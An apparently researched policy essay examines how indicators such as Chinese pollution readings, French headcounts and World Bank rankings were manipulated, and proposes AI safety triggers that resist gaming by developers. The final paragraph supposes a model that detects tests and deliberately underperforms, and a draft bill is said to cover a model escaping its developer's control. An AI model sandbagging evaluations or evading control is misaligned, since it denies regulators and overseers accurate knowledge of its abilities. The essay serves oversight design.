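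In 61 cities, including Beijing, the frequency of PM10 readings dropped by a statistically significant amount at the cutoff for a blue-sky day. Chance alone would produce such a drop in about five or six cities. Ghanem and Zhang found no such pattern for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which seldom kept a city from recording a blue-sky day, so the drop appeared where officials had something to gain. A second analysis, which compared similar cities, found that suspicious reporting was more likely on clear days with little wind, when residents would be less likely to notice.

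They call this evidence suggestive because it depends on their assumption that nobody can control pollution precisely. The test can also miss fraud, such as a city subtracting the same amount from every reading, which would shift the whole curve without creating a drop.

### Automatic monitors

China connected its monitoring stations directly to the central government, mostly in 2013 and 2014, which made a better test possible. Cities could no longer discard or rewrite PM10 readings before sending them, but the measuring equipment stayed the same. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compared readings from just before and just after the change at 654 stations in 123 cities.

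Reported PM10 rose immediately after the switch by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average afterwards. Neither satellite measurements nor the weather showed a similar jump. The rise was even larger, at 57 micrograms, in the 84 cities that switched on the government's deadline. Other cities might have timed their switch for a season when the air was improving, to hide their earlier false reports.

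Of the 74 cities with good enough data for a separate estimate, 33 had a statistically significant increase. The size of the jump suggests that the earlier test had found only part of the problem. Changing 151 to 149 on a few dozen days a year would hardly affect a city's average, so some cities must have falsified readings far from the threshold. Under-reporting was more common in poorer cities and more polluted ones. Online searches for face masks roughly tripled after the change, although the government was also publicising air pollution more at the time.

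Researchers questioned Beijing's figures in 2008, and the US embassy there started publishing its own readings the same year. The first automatic reports therefore came about five years after these public doubts and more than a decade after daily reporting started.

Greenstone and colleagues found no bunching in the automated data, but officials soon began interfering with the air around the sensors. In Xi'an, a district environment chief went to prison for 17 months for using cotton balls to alter readings in 2016 (Caixin Global, *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi'an Air Pollution Readings*, 2018). In Linfen, people tampered with six stations more than 100 times in about a year (Hou, *City told to correct problems of false air data*, 2018). A court sentenced five people to prison and 11 to shorter detention (Zou, *China to get tough with environmental data manipulation*, 2018).

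### Private operators

In 2016 the central government also transferred operation of the stations from cities to six private companies. It chose and paid the companies itself so that they would not depend on the cities. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that cities responded by giving those companies other work. The chance that a city had awarded a contract to the company monitoring it rose by 16.6 percentage points from a base of 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion.

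After a city signed such a contract, its stations reported less pollution, but satellite measurements didn't change. By a rough calculation, these arrangements undid between 65% and 130% of the reform's improvement in the cities concerned. Cities also punished fewer polluters within 15 kilometres of a station.

Yang (2026), who discussed the study at a conference, doubted that the satellite data could support such a strong conclusion. Each satellite reading covers an area about 10 kilometres across. If a city moved polluters a few kilometres away from its stations, the stations would correctly record cleaner air, but the satellite reading would stay the same. A city may also hire its assigned operator for ordinary reasons, such as convenience. Convenience doesn't easily explain why the leaders' promotion prospects mattered, but the evidence for collusion is weaker than the evidence for false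 reporting before automation. Yang added that even if the study is right, the reform made manipulation more expensive, because a city now has to pay for a contract instead of changing a number.

An outside evaluator of AI models could be open to the same influence. A developer that isn't allowed to pay for a safety test could still hire the evaluator for consulting or buy its software.

### French firms with 49 employees

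French firms take on new duties when they reach 50 employees. They must, for example, set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee, share profits with staff, and report their employment contracts to the government every month.

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examined French tax records from 1995 to 2007, focusing on about 200,000 manufacturing firms a year. The number of firms normally falls with size along a smooth curve, a power law. The French data had more firms with 46 to 49 employees than the curve predicts and fewer with 50 to about 58. Above that size, the number of firms followed the curve again, but at a lower level.

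The researchers used the size of these distortions to estimate what the duties cost. A firm that hires its 50th worker takes on extra costs of about a fifth of an average salary, and each further worker adds 2.3% of a salary. They estimated the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, mostly from unemployment, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

These estimates assume that the firms really are smaller. A firm that stops hiring at 49 avoids the duties lawfully, like an AI developer that trains a smaller model to stay below a compute threshold. A firm with 54 employees that declares 49 is misreporting. The two look identical in tax records because employers report their own headcount.

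Garicano and colleagues doubted that misreporting mattered much. Employers who misreported risked heavy fines and prison, and France had 2,190 inspectors, about one for every 100 firms with ten or more workers. Firms just below the threshold also invested more per worker, which suggested that they were using machines instead of hiring more workers.

Social security data contradict this. They list workers individually, so researchers can count a firm's employees without relying on the total it declares. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, found that the peak at 49 employees and the lasting drop after it appear in the declared totals but not in the counts reconstructed from social security data. They conclude that a large proportion of employers manipulate the size they declare.

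If they are right, the duties distort the economy less than the earlier study estimated, because a firm that lies about its size can keep its extra workers. Misreporting could also explain some of the evidence on investment. If a firm with 54 workers declares 49, its investment per worker appears about 10% higher than it is. Garicano and colleagues had noticed that the jump at 50 was less clear in payroll data, but they attributed this to the way those data count workers and found that their cost estimate hardly changed.

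France changed its rules in 2019. Many duties now depend on a standard headcount defined in social security law, and begin only after a firm has reached the threshold for five years in a row. The common definition makes it harder for firms to declare different numbers to different authorities. But a firm can lawfully avoid those duties by dropping below the threshold in one year out of five, which restarts the five-year count. It isn't clear whether fewer firms now bunch just below the thresholds.

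A real improvement in an indicator can also miss the purpose of the rule. China promoted officials partly on readings from water-quality stations, which detect only pollution from upstream. He, Wang and Zhang found that officials regulated polluters just upstream of a station more strictly and neglected those downstream. The readings were accurate, but they no longer represented the rest of the river.

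### The Doing Business ranking

In the cases so far, people distorted figures that were used to judge them. At the World Bank, the pressure came through the Bank itself, which published the figures. Its annual *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy they made it to run a company, and some governments set targets for their rank.

China ranked 78th in the World Bank's *Doing Business 2018*, published in October 2017. It would have ranked 85th if staff had not changed its data shortly before publication. The Bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) examines those changes and others made to the data for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan.

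Chinese officials had complained about their country's rank, and the Bank was asking its member governments, including China's, for more capital. The investigators concluded that the office of the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, had pressured staff, the Press Herald reported. Niepelt's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* reports that staff first tried to raise China's rank by including data from Hong Kong and, when that failed, changed the data on starting a business, legal rights for borrowers and lenders, and paying taxes. According to CFO, Georgieva thanked a senior director for doing his "bit for multilateralism", which he understood to mean not angering China during the negotiations over capital.

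Georgieva, who had become head of the International Monetary Fund by the time the report came out, disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role. The Fund's board reviewed the case in October 2021 and found that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly. The dispute is about who was responsible, as the Bank itself accepts that the data contained irregularities.

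Staff, rather than a statistical test, exposed the problem when they reported it internally in June 2020, more than two and a half years after publication. The World Bank's *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* (2020) announced a pause in the report that August, and the Bank abandoned the report in September 2021. Paul Romer, a former chief economist of the Bank, recalls in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that he had already warned that rankings were easy to manipulate.

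The World Bank's replacement for *Doing Business*, called *Business Ready*, first appeared in 2024, without an overall ranking. This removes the number governments cared about most, but the Bank still assesses the countries that own it. Public bodies that test AI models could come under similar pressure, because they answer to politicians who may want a domestic company to succeed.

### Manipulation that nobody finds

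These cases are a biased sample, because undetected manipulation never enters the record. Suppose 100 organisations manipulate an indicator and each has a 20% chance of exposure. Researchers could study only the 20 or so that were caught. Those cases would probably overrepresent clumsy methods and fields where a second measurement exists, such as a satellite reading or a social security file.

An indicator can be manipulated without falsifying any data, by skipping measurements that are likely to look bad. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for gaps in the records of more than 1,300 American air monitors. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer readings on days with a pollution alert, and 14 metropolitan areas had clusters of monitors with similar patterns. The remaining readings could all have been accurate. An AI developer could similarly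 skip a test when it expected a bad result.

AI triggers produce little of the kind of data that exposed these cases. Ghanem and Zhang had up to ten years of daily readings for each city, whereas only a handful of models have compute counts near any legal threshold. Few outsiders can repeat a developer's private tests. The laws are also new. California's had been in force for about 11 months in December 2026, whereas Volkswagen sold its rigged cars for about seven years before the EPA accused it. No developer has been proven to have manipulated a legal AI trigger, but this is therefore only weak evidence that none has done so.

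## Designing triggers that are harder to manipulate

Investigators exposed manipulation with portable emissions equipment, satellites and social security files, which gave them a second measurement to compare with the official one. Most AI triggers lack a second measurement, so their designers have to add one. Such protections take time or money, and some make an indicator harder to suppress but easier to inflate.

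### Measurement by outsiders

A developer that tests its own model can stop early or choose a weak test harness. Having someone else run the tests removes that choice. Reported pollution jumped after China automated its air monitors, which suggests that taking measurement away from interested parties can make a large difference. Independent testing also catches honest mistakes. The Hubble Space Telescope sent back blurred pictures in 1990 because its mirror's shape was off by about two microns. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) explains that the instruments for checking the mirror were also faulty, and that nobody had made an effective independent check.

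Outside testing needs enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal under which CAISI, the US government's testing centre, would evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the rule would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff to finish on time. A developer could also delay the evaluation past the deadline by answering questions slowly, unless the time CAISI spent waiting for answers didn't count.

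Private evaluators would add capacity, but someone has to choose and pay them. Under Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, independent evaluators would publish reviews of a developer's tests and risk reports. They would have no financial ties to the developer, and a rating and assignment system would prevent companies from seeking out a lenient evaluator, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The draft bill that Anthropic later took to Congress seems looser. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays that it would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

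A regulator could collect the fees and assign the evaluators itself, so that they don't depend on a developer for their next contract. It would also have to bar evaluators from taking other contracts from the developer, like those that Chinese cities awarded to the companies monitoring their air.

### Secret tests and longer windows

Secret or rotating questions make it harder for developers to prepare for a test the way they could with prompts from Chatbot Arena. But the evaluator has to keep writing new questions, outsiders can't check their quality, and secrecy does little to prevent suppression. Gasser and colleagues consider such tests necessary but insufficient, because the pressure to adapt continues whichever questions the evaluator uses.

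Developers will find it harder to suppress a dangerous-capability score if the evaluator also looks at a score they want to be high. Gasser and colleagues recommend using several measures that constrain one another, instead of one combined score that hides the conflicts between them. Suppose a new model's coding score predicts a hacking score of 70%, based on results from past models, but the model scores 40%. The evaluator could then demand more tests, and a developer suppressing the hacking score could avoid the discrepancy only by also lowering the coding score it advertises. Some honest developers would come under suspicion, because removing hacking material from the training data could produce the same gap.

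A longer averaging window protects against brief distortions like those in the currency fix. Suppose a prediction market puts a risk at 5%, and a trigger fires when the 30-day average reaches 10%. Someone who holds the price at 80% for a day raises the average by only 2.5 points. But if genuine news raises the price to 30% and it stays there, the average takes six days to reach the threshold. Averaging also doesn't filter out small distortions that last, like those Rasooly and Rozzi found on Manifold.

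### Smaller steps and a power to act below them

Graduated duties reduce the incentive to stay just under a threshold. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal hazard scale with safeguards for each level, like the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories.

Increasing a developer's burden in a few large steps helps less than increasing it smoothly. In the earlier example, hiding a point cost $10 million, so a $200 million burden tempted any developer within 20 points of the threshold to cheat. If the burden is split into four steps of $50 million, ten points apart, developers within 5 points of each step are tempted. Those ranges still total 20 points, so just as many developers may cheat, although each would hide at most 5 points. If hiding costs almost nothing, as it may in a private safety test, even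 a smooth increase won't deter them.

Regulators could have the power to impose duties on developers whose models fall below the threshold. This would cover developers that lawfully stay under it, for example by publishing synthetic data to reduce a compute count. There is little evidence that such a power works, since it is unclear whether the European Commission has ever used the one it has. The power also creates uncertainty for developers whose models are harmless, and officials could use it for political reasons.

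### Making the developer prove it

If a regulator has to prove that a model is dangerous, poor testing favours release. If the developer instead has to prove that the model is safe, poor testing counts against release. To show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds at a dangerous task less than 1% of the time, the developer would need about 300 attempts, even if the model failed all of them, because a model with a 1% success rate would fail 300 in a row about 5% of the time. If the developer ran only 30 attempts and the model failed them all, that would rule out only success rates above about 10%.

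The attempts also have to be serious. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) distinguishes exploring what a model can do from giving it harder and harder tasks until it starts to fail. Only the second sets an upper limit on its abilities. Painter, the policy director at METR, wanted outside experts to check which of these a company had done. A regulator could also give an outside team two weeks with the model and reject the developer's result if the team got much better performance from it.

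This standard will hold back some harmless models, because nobody can prove a negative about a very capable system. In early 2025, Painter already expected such proofs to become harder, and suggested that future commitments might depend on incident reports or on how people use a model. Real use is difficult to stage, but evidence from it may come after some harm has occurred, and the developer keeps the records.

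### Penalties and protected reports

A penalty makes manipulation less profitable only if it is large compared with what the developer saves, and New York's $1 million fine is too small. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. A developer can't escape this liability by lowering a test score, because it depends on harm. But liability applies only after the harm has happened, and a company can't pay in full for damage that exceeds its assets.

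The LIBOR appeals showed how hard it is to punish someone for choosing a convenient number within an honest range. A rule could require testing staff to record a best estimate and a range before managers discuss the consequences. If the published figure later differed, investigators could compare it with that record.

Whistleblower channels raise the chance of detecting manipulation. In the earlier example of ten people who know about a suppressed score, legal protection and a secure route to a regulator might raise each person's chance of reporting it from 5% to 15%. The chance of at least one report would then double to about 80%. World Bank staff exposed the altered *Doing Business* data, though belatedly. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, and others will contain details that could help an attacker, so the officials who receive them need security clearance and time to investigate.

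### Tests that expire

Every major evaluation framework should have a sunset clause, Gasser and colleagues argue, so that its tests lapse unless someone shows that they still work. They also want a permanent body to watch for signs that a measure is failing:

- Scores suddenly reach the maximum.
- The best models become hard to tell apart.
- Test results improve but real-world results don't.
- Test questions turn up in training data.

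Such a body would use these failures to learn how developers and models adapt, rather than just replacing the test. Gasser and colleagues acknowledge that no existing AI governance institution can do this. The body would also need steady funding, and each review would give companies another chance to lobby.

The rule for what happens after a test lapses matters as much as the date it lapses. If the trigger stopped working, developers would gain by delaying a replacement test. If the duties applied to every frontier model until a new test was ready, developers would want it finished, but a regulator that favoured strict controls might delay it.

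Deciding early how thresholds will be revised also helps. For AI in medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration asks for a plan that states in advance how the system will change and how the company will check each change. A safety framework could likewise fix its revision dates and method in advance, so that nobody rewrites a threshold just as a model is about to cross it.

### Combining three indicators

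Another protection is to use several indicators. Suppose there are three, each of which detects 90% of dangerous models and gives a false alarm for 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. If the trigger fires when at least two agree, the chance of detecting a dangerous model is

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972.

The chance of a false alarm is 0.1³ + 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.028. Manipulating one indicator changes these figures by an amount that depends on the rule:

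| The trigger fires if | Detection | False alarms | Detection if someone suppresses one indicator | False alarms if someone inflates one indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 72.9% | 0.1% | 0% | 1% |
| At least two agree | 97.2% | 2.8% | 81% | 19% |
| Any one fires | 99.9% | 27.1% | 99% | 100% |

The right rule therefore depends on which kind of manipulation the designer is worried about. A developer that wants to avoid delay can defeat the strictest rule by suppressing a single indicator, but doing so hardly affects the loosest one. A rival that wants to cause delay can always trigger the loosest rule but can seldom trigger the strictest.

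The loosest rule also raises many false alarms even when nobody cheats. If 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, on average it catches all 50 but raises 257 false alarms. About five in six alarms would be false, and officials would soon face pressure to ignore the rule. Requiring two indicators catches 49 of the dangerous models and raises 27 false alarms.

These figures get worse if the errors are correlated, for example because all three tests use the same harness. If the indicators always agree in half of all cases and are independent in the rest, the two-of-three rule detects 93.6% of dangerous models and has a 6.4% false alarm rate. If they always agree, the figures are 90% and 10%, the same as for a single indicator, which costs a third as much.

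Deliberate manipulation can be worse than correlated error. A developer that gives all three evaluators a weakened version of its model can suppress every result, and no voting rule will detect anything. An independent check that the evaluators have the real model would add more protection than a fourth test of the same version.

### Fixed rules or official judgement

Under a fixed rule, officials can't avoid an unpopular decision, and developers know what to prepare for. Officials using their own judgement can respond to dangers that a rule omits, and their decisions are harder to game because there is no exact threshold to stay under. The World Bank used both approaches in its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, a fund for outbreaks in the world's poorest countries.

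Most of the money came from bonds and similar insurance contracts that the Bank sold in 2017. Investors would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met numerical criteria. In return, they earned 6.9% above LIBOR on the safer bonds and 11.5% on the riskier ones, according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020). A committee could also release donors' money at its discretion from a smaller "cash window".

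The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions that all had to be met before its pandemic bond could pay out for a coronavirus. They included 250 deaths in the countries the Bank serves, at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries, growth that an outside firm judged exponential, and at least 12 weeks since the start of the outbreak. Euromoney's *When will coronavirus Covid-19 trigger the World Bank's pandemic bond* reports that the Bank dated the start of the Covid-19 outbreak to December 31, 2019, so the bond could not pay out before March 24, 2020, however bad the outbreak became.

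The growth condition first held on March 31, but the calculation needed another week of data. The firm's report was dated April 16, and the Bank allocated $195.84 million to 64 countries on April 27, almost 17 weeks after the outbreak began. All the money had reached them by September 30.

Supporters have a reasonable defence of this timing. Artemis pointed out that the design aimed to pay when the poorest countries needed the money, and that these countries had under 1% of the world's reported cases when the last condition was met. Donors also got more than the $107.2 million they had paid in premiums. But Meenan noted in *The future of pandemic financing* that those cases came from 59 countries, so there had been earlier signs of a severe crisis. The growth condition might also have failed if reported cases had followed a slightly different path.

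GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end* observed that the World Bank's pandemic bonds did not pay out for Ebola in 2019. The cash window provided $61.4 million for two Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and 2019. *Consider inequality*, an article published before the Covid-19 payout, reported that only two outbreaks since 2006 would have met the bonds' criteria.

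Nobody appears to have manipulated this trigger. Investors wanted objective criteria that left no room for argument, and Meenan suspects that the growth condition also made the insurance cheaper by making a payout less likely. But as with the rule that all three indicators must agree, each added condition makes the trigger more likely to miss a real emergency. An emergency with a 95% chance of meeting each of seven independent conditions would have only about a 70% chance of meeting them all.

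Developers could also manipulate the triggers in a safety law. Under Anthropic's draft bill, as Bot Mutiny describes it, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A developer could dispute each of these conditions, and careless testing might make a danger seem less "foreseeable". Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

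Officials can use discretion to do nothing. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the dilemma behind California's law: acting early may entrench bad rules, but waiting may leave people unprotected. The law tries to give officials better information before they decide. It lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that the government can check.

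Rules that let officials act before a model crosses the threshold, but not ignore the threshold once it has been crossed, would keep much of what is good in both approaches. The cash window did something similar when it paid for outbreaks that the bonds did not cover. To limit arbitrary decisions, the rules could require officials to publish their reasons and renew any order after a fixed time.

### Strict consequences or honest reports

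A trigger with stricter consequences gives a developer more reason to misjudge its own model. Anthropic accepted this argument when it gave up its implied promise to pause. In its Risk Reports, it can say that the risk across the industry is unacceptably high even while it goes ahead with its own model. If it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that it adds little to the danger others already create, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

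Williams and Freund still object that Anthropic is assessing itself. An outside party reviews each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but that doesn't establish whether Anthropic judged the danger correctly. Anthropic says that broader outside review isn't feasible yet because no established organisations do it. Williams and Freund reply that committing to use such organisations would help create them.

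Campaigners would rather keep the strict consequence but take the judgement away from the developer. In a September letter to the Senate's leaders, ARI (2026), an advocacy group for AI regulation, and other organisations asked for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits. They argued that when transparency is voluntary, companies decide how much to disclose.

But an audit doesn't remove the pressure. Auditors depend on engineers who know the model better than they do, and those engineers have a reason to say little if one remark could stop the company's main project.

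Developers might hide fewer results if those that report crossing a trigger faced a smaller burden. Suppose meeting a trigger's requirements costs $200 million, hiding a result costs nothing, and investigators catch 20% of developers that hide one. A developer that is caught pays the $200 million plus a fine. For reporting to be cheaper on average than hiding, the fine must exceed $800 million. If developers that report themselves pay only $120 million, the fine need only exceed $400 million. The saving should come from faster approval or less paperwork, because weaker safeguards would make the model more dangerous.

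### Audits and evaluators inside companies

| Law or proposal | Who checks the developer | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditors | Once a year | Enacted, audits from 2028 |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Before internal or outside use | Draft, most measures 18 months after enactment |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Before release | Bill in Congress |
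| Amodei's plan | Embedded evaluators, plus government or licensed testers | During development and before release | Proposal, partly voluntary at Anthropic |

An annual audit can show whether a company followed its procedures, but a developer may train, release and replace a model between two audits. An evaluator inside the company can watch the tests as they happen and see which ones the staff abandon. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* cites precedents for this in banking, nuclear power and defense, where Pentagon staff work inside contractors' factories.

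Evaluators who spend years alongside a developer's staff may come to see things as the company does. Evaluators need the right to report what they find. Anthropic's redactions, for example, limited what METR could publish about its forecasts. Someone also has to act on the report. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York heard about Barclays' dishonest rates in 2008, four years before Barclays settled.

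Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators could rely on a regulator with enforcement powers. Its sponsors promise civil penalties and emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would have to wait 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. Some external audits may start sooner, because a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026.

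Amodei wrote in November that evaluators with roughly the same access as employees had already begun work at Anthropic. The plan for legislation goes further than the company's October draft. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the plan would let the government block both releases and internal training that posed an unacceptable risk, through a defined process meant to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Developers would also have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally.

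Two of Amodei's principles would limit the speed of development, and they need their own indicators. One idea is a waiting period before a model with "significantly greater capabilities" can help build its successors. A developer could avoid the wait by arguing that each new model was only slightly better than the last, or by making each improvement smaller. Anthropic's own 14-day wait applies after every model is trained, so there is no capability score to dispute, although a company could still choose when to call the training finished.

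The SAFE AI Act would let regulators limit either the growth of capabilities or the inputs to development. Inputs are easier to count but are a less reliable guide to progress.

### A biological weapons trigger, rebuilt

Suppose a developer tests its own model with written questions about biology, and its managers decide whether the result requires safeguards that cost $200 million. If the model is dangerous and an honest test would detect this 90% of the time, suppressing the score saves the developer $180 million on average.

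A better trigger would start with tests by three outside teams, each working separately on a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous questions. The first team watches novices attempt individual laboratory steps with a harmless microbe, with and without the model's help. A trial of the whole procedure would be better evidence but could take most of a year. The second team asks the model written questions from a private pool that changes each time. The third, made up of biologists, tries to get usable advice out of the model by any method it likes. The regulator compares the scores of the non-refusing and commercial versions on ordinary tasks to check that they match.

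Developers pay into a common fund, and the regulator assigns the teams of evaluators. Evaluators can't accept other work from a developer for three years after testing its models. They have eight weeks from when they get full access to finish testing. If they take longer, the developer may release the model with the safeguards in place, so a shortage of evaluators doesn't block every release or lead to untested models being released without safeguards.

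One positive result leads to a month of further testing and temporary filters, at a cost of $5 million. Two positive results require the full safeguards before release. Assuming that each team is right 90% of the time and that their errors are independent, a harmless model faces an average cost of

0.271 × $5 million + 0.028 × $200 million ≈ $7 million.

If a single positive result required the full safeguards, the average would be $54 million.

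The developer of a dangerous model now gains much less by deceiving one team. Doing so lowers its chance of needing the full safeguards from 97.2% to 81%, which saves $32.4 million on average, compared with $180 million under the original trigger. With a 20% chance of detection, a fine of $162 million would cancel that gain, whereas the original trigger would need a fine of $900 million. Rivals and campaigners can submit alarming demonstrations, but these can lead only to further testing, so outsiders can't supply either of the two positive results.

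The regulator applies the rule and can't waive it. It can also impose the safeguards for 60 days on a model with fewer than two positive results, if it publishes its reasons. A developer that disagrees must prove its case and keep the safeguards in place meanwhile. The developer's staff record their own best estimate before they see the teams' results, and can report problems directly to the regulator. The tests expire after a year. If replacements aren't ready by then, every new frontier model needs the safeguards until they are.

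This would be slow and expensive, and it would still depend on the three teams measuring the model's true abilities. If the model detected the tests and deliberately underperformed for all three teams, the regulator might learn of the danger only from what people did with the model after release.
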